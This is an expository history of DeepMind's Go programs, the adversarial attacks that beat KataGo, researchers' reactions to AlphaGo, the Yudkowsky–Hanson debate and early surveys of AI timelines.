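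### Fan Hui, Lee Sedol and Ke Jie

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships, and won their formal match 5–0. No program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap before. They also played five informal games with much less thinking time, which both sides had agreed in advance would not count toward the match. Fan Hui won two of those, and the combined score of 8–2 is a better guide to how far ahead AlphaGo was that autumn.

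Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016, DeepMind gave the program larger networks and retrained its value network on games the full program had played using search. AlphaGo beat Lee, who had won 18 world titles, by four games to one.

One of the match's two best-known moves was move 37 of game two, a "shoulder hit", in which a stone is placed diagonally against an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, said in an interview that players learn from childhood to make this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. Some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the interview along with a new account by Marc Lanctot, who helped to build AlphaGo and watched from DeepMind's London office. Lanctot recalls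 that the colleague narrating the game there stopped short, and the group spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the move was for. Hassabis (2026) says in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it.

Google puts the chance of anyone playing move 37 at 1 in 10,000. If that was the policy network's probability, the selection rule shows how AlphaGo could still find the move. After 10,000 simulations, the bonus for an untried move with P = 0.0001 is 5 × 0.0001 × 100 = 0.05, which is rarely enough to get it tried. After a million simulations the bonus is 0.5, which is enough unless some other move is already winning comfortably. Once the search has tried the move, the results count for more and more, so a program that began by imitating people can end up playing a move that people almost never would.

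It is harder to say whether move 37 won the game. Most of the people who call it decisive worked on AlphaGo, and AlphaGo won three other games against Lee without a move as famous.

Lee won game four with the help of his move 78, which Go players nicknamed "God's Touch" and to which Google gives the same odds of 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo may have missed it because its selection rule seldom sends simulations to a reply to which the policy network assigns a very low probability, particularly several moves ahead, where there are fewer simulations. Ignoring most moves saves the program an enormous amount of work, but occasionally the best move is among those ignored.

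In January 2017 a new version, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against the strongest professionals and won them all. AlphaGo also beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie 3–0 that year, according to the University of Alberta's *AlphaGo evolution*.

### AlphaGo Zero: no human games

Later in 2017 DeepMind published a program that had never seen a human game. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, replaced the two networks with a single one, which takes a position and gives both the move probabilities p and the estimate v of who will win. They also dropped the fast playouts. Training went round in a loop:

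1. The network starts with random weights, so its moves are random too.
2. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move with the same selection rule as before. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, π, which usually describes better play than p does.
3. At the end of the game, the rules determine the winner, z, as +1 or −1.
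4. The training adjusts the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. The improved network guides the next games, so the search finds even better moves.

The quantity that the training tries to make small is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²

where θ stands for the weights and the last term is a small penalty on large ones. Suppose the player to move went on to win, so z = 1, and the network had estimated v = 0.2. The first term is then 0.64. If the search gave 90 per cent of its simulations to one move and 10 per cent to another, while the network had given them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the second term is 0.55. It would fall to 0.33, its lowest possible value here, if the network had agreed with the search. In effect, the network learns to see at once what previously took 1,600 simulations to discover.

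After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which DeepMind had trained for several months. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it beat that version 100–0 under the Seoul match's time limits. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games, and it beat AlphaGo Master 89–11.

| Program | Known for | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Beating Fan Hui, October 2015 | 3,144 |
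| AlphaGo Lee | Beating Lee Sedol, March 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 60–0 online, January 2017 | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No human games, 2017 | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | | 3,055 |

In the last row, AlphaGo Zero's network chose moves without search, yet it was nearly as strong as the full program that had beaten Fan Hui using search. Adding search raised AlphaGo Zero's rating by more than 2,000 points.

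To test whether human examples helped, DeepMind also trained an identical network to predict the moves in human games. That network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours.

Most of AlphaGo Zero's improvement over AlphaGo Lee seems to have come from better methods rather than from dropping human knowledge. AlphaGo Master used the same new kind of network and training loop as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the old hand-designed inputs and fast playouts. It was rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and AlphaGo Zero was rated only 327 points above Master. The more important result was that the method worked without any human examples, because for many problems nobody has 160,000 expert solutions to copy.

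AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of what people know about Go, including many of the standard corner sequences that players had refined over centuries. It later replaced some of these with its own sequences, which Silver says professionals now study. But it learned late about "ladders", simple chains of captures across the board that human beginners learn in their first lessons.

Its designers still helped it by providing the rules and a way of scoring finished games, and by arranging its inputs as a 19-by-19 grid. They also built in the fact that rotating or reflecting the board produces an equivalent Go position.

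### AlphaZero and MuZero: one method for several games

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) describes AlphaZero, which used nearly the same training loop for chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. Rotating the board changes a chess or shogi position, so AlphaZero made no use of symmetry. It also allowed for draws. DeepMind used the same settings for all three games, except for the amount of randomness added to encourage exploration, which depended on the typical number of legal moves.

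Each of AlphaZero's opponents was among the strongest programs at its game. Each match had 100 games, with a minute for each move. The paper graphs the ratings without listing them, but the Elo formula converts each match score into a rating lead.

| Game | Opponent | Won–drawn–lost | Rating lead that the score implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28–72–0 | about 100 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90–2–8 | about 400 |
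| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after 3 days' training | 60–0–40 | about 70 |

The chess lead looks modest because top programs often draw. The Go result is against the weaker version of AlphaGo Zero, because DeepMind did not repeat the 40-day training run.

Programmers who knew chess and shogi well had spent years building Stockfish and Elmo, which included long lists of hand-chosen features and rules for discarding bad lines. AlphaZero outperformed Stockfish after four hours of training and Elmo after less than two. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes AlphaZero as the first program to show that a game-playing method can be both general and strong.

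The four-hour figure is misleading, though, because DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games. A single chip would have needed more than two years. The chess match was also an imperfect comparison of methods, because AlphaZero ran on four of these chips and Stockfish on ordinary processors, and there is no agreed way to compare the power of the two kinds of hardware.

DeepMind trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of the three games, as it had for each Atari game, and the chess network could not play shogi.

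AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, appeared in *Nature* in 2020 in *Mastering Atari, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model*. AlphaZero's search used programmed rules to work out what position each move would lead to. MuZero instead learned its own model of how a game unfolds and searched with that, so the same approach could also play Atari games without being given their rules. It still had to practise on the real games to learn the model.

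### What the programs still needed

AlphaGo Zero used no human examples, AlphaZero dropped most of the design specific to Go, and MuZero's search used no programmed rules. Three requirements remained throughout, although someone who saw only this sequence could reasonably expect the next program to need even less.

All of the programs needed a clear score to train on: z, the result of the game, which the rules of Go determine at the end of every game. Most human work has no such score, and a program trained on a poor substitute will learn to maximise the substitute.

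They also needed a simulator, either a perfect one or one they could learn from plenty of experience. A Go program can try a move, see what follows and take it back, but a surgeon can't do that with a patient. Building a model accurate enough to replace the patient would be a major scientific achievement.

The programs also needed a vast amount of practice. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 50 years would finish about 180,000. AlphaGo Zero played 27 times as many in its first three days and about 160 times as many in its 40-day run. When each attempt takes a week or puts someone at risk, this method works only if a simulator can replace most of the attempts.

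Silver and colleagues described their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and both players can see everything. Poker doesn't fit that description because players hide their cards, and the program that beat leading poker professionals in 2017 used another method. Bluffing is a fairly mild complication compared with those of most jobs.

The AlphaGo experiments gave the across-domain half of the overtaking argument what it had lacked before 2016, a learning program that beat the best people at a very hard game. But the Go results didn't show how long it would take to find methods that worked without a score or a simulator. Researchers at the time disagreed about what to make of this.

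### When people beat the programs again

On ratings alone, Go was the best evidence yet for the within-domain claim that machines stay ahead once they pass people. DeepMind's programs gained about 2,000 points in the two years from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero, far faster than chess programs had improved. The Go ratings come from games between closely related programs, so they probably exaggerate the gain, but by 2017 no professional had a realistic chance of beating the strongest program in a normal game.

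Five years later, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) found a way to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, which learns by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, they trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo, with less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at a setting far stronger than any human player.

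The program that beat KataGo did not play Go well, and amateurs could beat it. It won by steering the game into an unusual kind of position that KataGo evaluated very inaccurately. For most of the game KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before its position collapsed.

People could copy the trick. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied the attacking program's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 per cent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other people used the same approach against several other leading programs.

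Letting KataGo search for longer did not solve the problem. When it examined 10 million positions before each move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, it lost 72 per cent of the games. A replica of AlphaZero was also vulnerable. Wang and colleagues report that a separate group trained opponents against the replica that won 90 per cent of games when it played without search and 65 per cent when it searched a moderate amount.

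In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training the program on the positions it got wrong, and the original opponent soon stopped winning. With more training, however, that opponent learned a variation on its strategy and won 47 per cent of its games against a patched version of KataGo.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more thoroughly:

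- **More examples of the weakness.** A new opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against KataGo's version of May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily.
- **Nine rounds of attack and repair.** The researchers trained an attacker, trained KataGo to resist it, and repeated this. A fresh attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power, then won 81 per cent of games. But it won only 4 per cent when the defender searched eight times as many positions. The last attacker from the nine rounds did better, winning 42 per cent against a defender that searched far more than that.
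- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a new program around a vision transformer, a design that other researchers use for images. It lost 78 per cent of its games to an adapted attacker.

The defences made attacks harder but did not stop them. Builders could easily protect a program against attacks they already knew about, but not against new ones. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that practises only against copies of itself may rarely meet the positions that all the copies misjudge, so its training doesn't correct the mistake. DeepMind had guarded against a related problem in 2015 by making the first AlphaGo practise against a random selection of its earlier versions. Training against a more varied population of opponents might work better, though it would take more computing power.

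The within-domain claim holds if being ahead means playing better Go against ordinary opponents, because machines have extended their lead there. If it means that no person can beat the machine, the claim was false for KataGo, at least from 2022 to 2024. Checkers is the only one of the three board games in which a human win can be ruled out for good, because researchers have solved it.

Elo ratings do not capture the difference, because they put every player on a single scale. The attacker's 97 per cent score against KataGo would give it a rating about 600 points higher than KataGo's and far above any professional's, yet the attacker loses to amateurs. Ratings from ordinary games therefore cannot show whether a program has this kind of weakness. KataGo had been public for about three years, and professionals had used it to study, before anyone exploited this one.

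Defenders of the claim can fairly reply that a machine found the weakness and people learned it from the machine, which makes the episode less of a human comeback than it first appears. But someone who wants to cheat a program can also use a machine to find its weaknesses. For most work, average performance decides whether an employer would prefer the machine, and on that measure the Go record supports the overtaking argument. But in jobs where somebody profits from the machine's mistakes, such as detecting fraud or guarding a computer network, a program could be better than any person on a normal day and still be a poor replacement for one.

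## What researchers concluded from AlphaGo at the time

When journalists asked researchers about AlphaGo in early 2016, the researchers mostly discussed how hard Go was, how early the win had come, and whether the same methods would work on other problems. Few gave a date for human-level AI.

Remarks like these show that a well-informed person held a view on a particular day, but not how many others shared it. Recollections from years later are even weaker evidence, especially when the speaker now works for a company that benefits from the story.

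### The first reactions

On 28 January 2016, the day after Google announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (Conn, 2016) collected reactions for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on risks from AI. Francesca Rossi of IBM said that researchers had been waiting for computers to master Go but "did not expect this to happen so soon". She thought the techniques seemed general enough to use outside games.

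Stuart Russell was impressed, but he found it hard to say whether the result was as big as Kasparov's defeat, because Fan Hui was not the world champion. Still, Fan Hui had lost every formal game, and Russell could not confidently predict that people would stay ahead at Go for much longer. Bart Selman, another senior AI researcher, called AlphaGo the first clear hybrid of deep learning and a search method. He considered it a more significant advance in AI than Deep Blue, and thought superhuman Go was now quite likely within reach.

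None of the three mentioned human-level AI in the article. They were answering questions about a board game, so the omission is weak evidence of what they expected in the long run. Rossi's remark about generality comes closest to the half of the overtaking argument that deals with AI across domains, but she was talking about where the techniques might be useful, not about machines matching people at everything.

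After AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, Geoffrey Hinton told Maclean's that he was surprised by how quickly DeepMind had progressed. He thought the result mattered because strong Go players rely on intuition to see where a good move might be before they have worked anything out, and people had thought computers couldn't do that. In his view, neural networks gave AlphaGo this kind of intuition, which earlier programs had lacked.

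But his only timeline for human-level AI was still "more than five years". He was pretty confident that AI would not make human labour obsolete within five years, and fairly confident that he would never have to deal with it himself. He was 68, which suggests he expected a wait of at least a decade or two, a view he gave up in 2023. He also guessed that AlphaGo had used hundreds of kilowatts, around ten thousand times the roughly 30 watts used by Lee's brain. He expected that good common sense would need much bigger networks.

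Alex Irpan, who had spent two semesters researching Monte Carlo tree search, posted his thoughts on Facebook after each game of the Lee match and later published them almost unedited. After the first game, Irpan (2016) was exasperated by people who expected AGI within a few years, and wrote that it was "still pretty far away". Then he noticed that he was behaving like a typical AI researcher. He thought Andrew Ng, a prominent researcher, typified the attitude, being extremely optimistic about AI's long-term potential and relentlessly pessimistic about its current limitations. This is much the same attitude as the belief that human-level AI was inevitable but distant.

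Irpan, who admired AlphaGo, moved his forecast for AGI to a later date in the same week that the program beat Lee. After game four he was 75 per cent confident that AGI was 20 to 40 years away (2036–2056). Within days, after arguing about it on Facebook, he changed this to 50 per cent confidence in 30 to 55 years (2046–2071), with more weight on the later part of the range.

The press was more dramatic. *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, a Scientific American column written during the match, ran under a line describing "a decisive step on the road to overtaking the natural variety" of intelligence. That line also gave no date for when AI would do so.

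### How surprising was the win?

News reports often said that AlphaGo had arrived ten years early, a figure that came largely from a 2014 forecast by Rémi Coulom. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, published just before the Lee match, Brundage (2016) argued that the figure made AlphaGo's success look more sudden than it was. He knew of no rigorous survey of experts on computer Go. At a conference in early 2015, he had asked Michael Bowling, who had led the work on a nearly unbeatable poker program, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling had said five years at most. In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend in the best programs' ratings and predicted that they would surpass humans in four years, which was off by one year.

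There had also been public evidence of this progress since December 2014, when DeepMind released a paper on a neural network that chose Go moves without search and picked the same move as strong players 55 per cent of the time. Irpan wrote in January 2016 that the obvious next step after that paper was to combine such a network with tree search without making it too slow. He found AlphaGo "very impressive, but not surprising", and pointed out that Coulom had made his forecast before the paper appeared.

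Brundage also thought that people should allow for the resources DeepMind had put into AlphaGo. The largest version ran on 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, far more than any earlier Go program had used. On 48 CPUs and one GPU, it would have rated only slightly above Crazy Stone and its rival Zen. Fifteen to twenty people had worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's Go program. If a company spends many times more on a problem than anyone has before, faster progress on that problem is less surprising and is weaker evidence of how fast the rest of AI is moving.

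With the algorithm held fixed, extra hardware took AlphaGo from amateur to professional level, an observation that can also support a more worrying conclusion. Brundage inferred that human players occupy a fairly narrow band of possible skill, and that a team with the hardware of ten or twenty years later might have crossed the whole band in one step. He also extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match, and found that the extra time alone might bring AlphaGo to about Lee's level. That was a good forecast, although DeepMind had also improved the program by then.

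### People who say AlphaGo changed their minds

The fullest accounts come from two OpenAI researchers in a podcast interview nine years later, *Jakub Pachocki and Szymon Sidor* (2025). Pachocki, now the company's chief scientist, was studying theoretical computer science when AlphaGo appeared. He had expected AI that could truly reason to take a long time and to need much larger computers and much better mathematics. He had seen the failure of programs at Go as clear evidence that "there's something deep that we're missing". He reconsidered because DeepMind had steered a search with the kind of neural network that others used for vision. A win through better hand-written rules might not have impressed him. He began to wonder whether neural networks were something to study by experiment, like a physical phenomenon, without waiting for the theory.

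AlphaGo changed Pachocki's view of how long AI would take and what it would require. He was already working on the foundations for AI, and he does not say that AlphaGo convinced him it would come.

Sidor, who had gone to MIT to study robotics, says AlphaGo was "so eye-opening" that he knew he wanted to work on AI. Yet when he joined OpenAI, its stated aim of building AGI sounded "a little bit BS" to him, and he did not believe AGI would come very fast. He remembers a company event at SpaceX where someone, probably Musk, asked everyone who expected AI within five years to raise a hand, but told the SpaceX staff not to vote. Sidor and Pachocki smirked at each other because they thought the OpenAI staff's answers would be just as random.

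Other recollections provide less evidence. In *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the roboticist Eric Jang says that AlphaGo was one of the things that got him into the field, but this is a statement about his career, not AGI. According to Sequoia Capital, Misha Laskin read the AlphaGo paper just after finishing a doctorate in quantum physics, saw in it "a real glimpse" of life among superintelligence, and changed course. This is the closest of these accounts to a conversion, but Sequoia has invested in the AI company he later co-founded, so it has a reason to favor the story.

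David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, held this belief before AlphaGo. In a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said he had decided as an undergraduate that recreating something like human intelligence was the only really significant step left for computer science.

Others followed the news about games but did not change their minds for long. Guzey writes in *How my views on AI changed every year 2017-2024* that in 2017 he thought AGI would need unknown methods inspired by biology and would take decades. He became more optimistic for a while in 2019, when programs beat top players at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft 2. Then he watched a long analysis of the StarCraft program's games, decided that it had won through speed and precision with little grasp of strategy, and returned to his old view. He says he has done very little technical research, so his account is better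 evidence of what interested outsiders thought than of what researchers thought.

AlphaGo brought some of these people into the field and made at least one revise his timeline, but none of them says they thought human-level AI was impossible until AlphaGo persuaded them otherwise. Only a handful of accounts exist, and interviewers seek out people who went on to build AI, so others may have changed their minds without anyone recording it. But if AlphaGo had created the belief that human-level AI was coming, the best-known people it drew into the field would probably say so.

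### Could one simple method pull ahead quickly?

AlphaGo revived an argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. They had debated since 2008 whether a single AI project could improve so fast that it overtook the rest of the world, an event they called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects the exchange. Both men took human-level AI seriously but disagreed about where ability comes from. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights into how to design a mind could greatly increase its ability. Hanson thought most ability consists of many small pieces of knowledge and specialised tools, which no single team could produce alone.

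During the Lee match, Yudkowsky (2016) wrote in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that events had gone the way his side of the debate implied, with DeepMind leaping past everyone else on one big idea. DeepMind had not bought components from other makers of Go programs, and it had ignored most of their accumulated small improvements. AlphaGo had gone from beating a European champion to beating Lee in five months. Andrew Ng had compared worrying about the dangers of AGI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and Yudkowsky joked that Mars had become overpopulated five months after the first landing. After Lee won game four, Yudkowsky added a note at the top of the post admitting that AlphaGo's loss partly invalidated it. He wrote that machines might spend longer than he had thought in a stage where they are superhuman but still have flaws that a person can exploit.

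Hanson answered in *How Different AGI Software* that a Go program is an ordinary kind of product. He observed that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve a single product a great deal with one innovation, although such big gains are rare and most value comes from many small ones. A nation's economy grows far more steadily because it is the sum of thousands of such products, and no one innovation matters much to the total. AGI would need near-human competence at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so he expected it to develop as a nation does, through many teams sharing their work. He said he could change his mind if a data set of software projects showed that some class of AI programs gains more from single innovations, across a wider range of uses, than other software does.

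The dispute resumed in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games. Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, argued roughly like this:

1. On Hanson's view, accumulated human knowledge is what stops AI from gaining ability quickly in many areas at once.
2. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries.
3. DeepMind threw all of it away, simplified the program, and got a stronger player after three days of training.
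4. So accumulated knowledge is a weaker barrier than Hanson supposed.

He added that all this happened without any program redesigning itself, although he had once expected self-redesign to be the main cause of rapid gains. He admitted that AlphaGo "clearly isn't a general AI". His theory had been too cautious about Go, and he admitted that he had lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress.

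Hanson replied that computer scientists already had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as programs for sorting lists and linear regression, which fits a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another such tool. But engineers still solved most problems by combining many tools in complicated ways, and he doubted that this was anywhere near the last one they would need. He thought progress had been slow when averaged over everything people do, and that at past rates human-level AI might take centuries.

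Yudkowsky was right that a general method had replaced centuries of specialised knowledge in Go, and anyone who thought such knowledge was a strong barrier should have become less sure of it. But Hanson's argument was about breadth, and he was right that this result covered only one domain. Their disagreement would have been settled by a simple system that became better at many unrelated tasks at once as its builders gave it more computing power. DeepMind did not have one in 2017, since even AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. Yudkowsky, who is not a neutral judge, has since written that reality turned out more extreme than his own side of the debate, because so little complexity was enough to produce systems that generalise.

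### What was easy about Go

Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in a May 2017 blog post, *AlphaGo, in context*, that a win at Go was weaker evidence about other problems than people assumed. He listed seven properties that make Go easier for a program. The game has no element of chance, both players see everything, and they choose from a fixed set of separate moves, unlike the continuous movements of an arm. The programmers have a perfect simulator. A game lasts only about 200 moves, and the result is clear and quick to compute, so a program can learn from a huge number of attempts. It can also start from large collections of human games.

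Karpathy compared Go with a robot's task of picking objects out of a warehouse bin, which has almost none of these advantages. A robot's trials are slow, and it may break things. After AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, he added a note to the post saying that 95 per cent of it still applied. That seems fair, since the new program did without only one of the advantages and depended on the other six as much as before.

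This list also implies that the same methods should do well wherever the conveniences exist. Google DeepMind (2026) describes AlphaProof, a program for proving mathematical statements, as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design. AlphaProof combined AlphaZero's learning and search with language models, and in 2024, together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rossi had been right that the techniques would work outside games. The example also supports Karpathy, because a formal proof is a lot like a game of Go: each step follows fixed rules, and a computer can check whether the proof succeeds.

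In *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, from September 2017, the roboticist Rodney Brooks distinguished *performance* on a task from *competence* in the area around it. People are used to judging one another's competence from a single performance, and he thought this habit misleads them when they judge machines. If a person says that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee in a park, we can safely assume that they also know what shape a Frisbee is, about how far someone can throw one and whether it is good to eat. A program may produce the same caption without any of this knowledge.

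The gap between performance and competence also exists in Go. A person who could beat Lee Sedol could presumably also teach a beginner, or adapt to slightly different rules after a minute's explanation, but AlphaGo could do neither. Amateurs later beat KataGo, another Go program, which is an even better example than any Brooks had in 2017 because it shows the gap inside the game itself.

His distinction undermines the argument that because machines beat people at Go, they are close to beating people at everything else. It is less of a problem for the view that machines will pass people one task at a time, which doesn't assume that success at one task predicts success at another. For example, an employer who needs captions for a million photographs may not care whether the program knows that Frisbees are inedible.

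### Built-in knowledge against more computing power

In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (January 2018), the New York University psychologist Gary Marcus disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had mastered Go without human knowledge. He pointed out that people had built in the tree search, the rules and a type of network that suits patterns on a grid. He compared this to what many psychologists think infants are born with, such as a basic grasp of objects, places and causes. He concluded that AI would need more built-in structure of this sort, and that researchers who hoped to learn everything from a blank slate were misreading AlphaGo Zero, their best example.

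Richard Sutton drew almost the opposite conclusion in a short essay of March 2019, *The Bitter Lesson*. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Computing power keeps getting much cheaper.
2. Researchers like to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, and in the short run this helps.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the added complexity makes it harder to use more computing power.
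4. Search and learning keep improving as computing power grows.
5. So general methods based on search and learning eventually win, by a wide margin.

In "The Bitter Lesson", Rich Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. In each, researchers who had spent years thinking about the structure of the problem lost to others who used simpler methods on bigger machines. The lesson is bitter because researchers find the losing approach more satisfying to work on.

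Brooks answered within a week, arguing that human ingenuity was still needed, but in different parts of the work. In image recognition, for example, people no longer wrote rules for finding edges, but they designed networks to recognise an object wherever it appeared in the picture, and they put a great deal of effort into choosing and labelling the data. He also doubted that computing power would keep getting cheaper at the old rate.

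Marcus and Sutton agreed on most of the facts about AlphaGo Zero, including that people had written its search algorithm, which added more than 2,000 points to its rating. Marcus counted the search as built-in knowledge, while Sutton counted it as a general method that makes good use of computing power. Sutton's classification fits the Go programs better, because the same search worked for chess and shogi with hardly any changes, and the knowledge DeepMind removed at each step was specific to a particular game. A weaker version of Marcus's point still holds, because people had to invent the search, and Sutton's essay doesn't show that researchers had already found every general method they would need.

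This matters for timelines because forecasters can extrapolate growth in computing power but not the arrival of missing ideas. Sutton took his examples from problems where general methods had already won by 2019. It was still unclear whether they would also win on the remaining problems, such as common sense and handling unfamiliar objects.

### Could anything have served as a warning?

In October 2017, Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* attacked researchers' confidence that AGI was distant. It starts with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke filled a room where students were completing a questionnaire. Students who were alone reacted 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care reacted only 10 per cent of the time. Yudkowsky argues that people are afraid of looking foolish.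 A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no event would serve as a fire alarm for AGI, because people would always be able to explain a new result away. He treated AlphaGo as smoke, a sign of fire that people could still dispute. He thought it showed that existing techniques were more general than he had expected, whereas Deep Blue had mostly shown that chess was easier than people had thought. But a critic could reply that Go had also turned out to be easier than people thought, and there were no earlier cases to show how soon AGI follows a computer's victory at the game.

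Yudkowsky also cited experts who had thought their own inventions were far away. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years off, and two years later the brothers flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he produced one. At a conference where famous researchers agreed that AGI was very distant, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two tentatively answered. One suggested that a robot could not empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and the other said that programs would not reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, puzzles in which common sense determines what a pronoun refers to. Scores were then between 50 and 60 per cent, and a few months later a new method reached about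 70.

The Wright and Fermi examples are hand-picked. Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky made the opposite mistake, and anyone could list many inventions that really were fifty years away when people said so. Yudkowsky accepts this, but argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is poor evidence of distance. That is a good argument against being sure that AGI was distant, but it does not make AGI more likely to be near, and he did not say it was.

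A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay illustrated the idea with a 20-sided die. Someone who rolls it until a 1 comes up should expect to need 20 rolls. After ten failures they should still expect to need 20 more, even if the next roll turns out to be a 1. If breakthroughs in AI arrive like this, a forecaster can say "decades" year after year, reason correctly each time, and still be completely surprised when the breakthrough comes. The estimate should change only with evidence about the die itself, such as evidence that it has fewer sides than people thought.

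### How far one surprise should move a date

AlphaGo can be treated as evidence of that kind. Suppose a researcher in early 2016 expected human-level AI in 40 years. Coulom's ten-year forecast for Go had just come true in about two, so it was too long by a factor of five. If forecasts for the whole of AI are wrong by the same factor, 40 years becomes 8. If the mistake was only about Go, 40 years stays 40. A researcher who gives the first possibility a weight of 20 per cent gets an average of

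0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 40 = 33.6

or about 34 years. A spectacular surprise has moved the date by six years, from 2056 to 2050.

The average depends heavily on the weight, and at 80 per cent it would be about 14 years. The disputes over AlphaGo were largely about how high the weight should be. Sutton's view that the same general methods win everywhere was a reason to set it high, while Karpathy's list was a reason to set it low.

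It also matters which forecast one starts from:

| Forecast | Years expected | Years it took | 40 years becomes | Average with a 20% weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coulom on Go, 2014 | 10 | 2 | 8 | 34 |
| Hut on Go, 1997 | 100 | 19 | 8 | 34 |
| Yamashita on Go, 2011 | 4 | 5 | 50 | 42 |
| Simon on chess, 1957 | 10 | 40 | 160 | 64 |

AlphaGo came slightly later than Yamashita's trend line predicted, so someone who had relied on that trend line would have had no reason to expect human-level AI any sooner. People who revised their expectations only because Coulom's forecast was wrong were either choosing the forecast that made AlphaGo look most dramatic or had never heard of the others.

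Whether human-level AI will arrive at all needs a separate calculation. Suppose the same researcher was 80 per cent sure that machines could eventually match people at everything, and otherwise suspected that human intuition would always be out of reach. Suppose also that a program had a 20 per cent chance of beating the best Go players by 2016 if machines could get there eventually, but only a 5 per cent chance if they couldn't. After AlphaGo's victory, the probability that they can is

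(0.8 × 0.20) / (0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.05) = 0.94

The numbers are invented, but they show how AlphaGo could make someone considerably surer that human-level AI was coming while still expecting it to be more than thirty years away. A program that plays Go well is strong evidence against the idea that machines can't have anything like intuition. It is much weaker evidence about how long the other abilities will take, because that depends on how similar they are to Go. For people who were already sure, as John McCarthy had been, the first figure could hardly rise, so a researcher who started at 99 per cent would have ended at 99.7.

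## What surveys of researchers found from 1972 to 2019

Surveys, unlike interviews, put the same question to everyone on a list. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) identifies 19 surveys that asked when human-level AI, or something like it, would arrive. Different surveys may have asked about quite different machines, even when they reported the same headline date.

### Whom the surveys asked

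The oldest survey is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists, which the AI researcher Donald Michie published the following year. Michie wrote almost nothing about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself, according to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*. In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1956 workshop that founded the field, and participants voted with wireless handsets. They included all the workshop's surviving members, some graduate students and a few theorists.

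After that, organisers surveyed people who were already interested in AGI. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) surveyed 21 people at a 2009 conference on building AGI. Six were doctoral students and one was a patent attorney, and AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes the group as probably highly selected for optimism about how soon AGI would arrive. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) collected 35 responses at another small conference.

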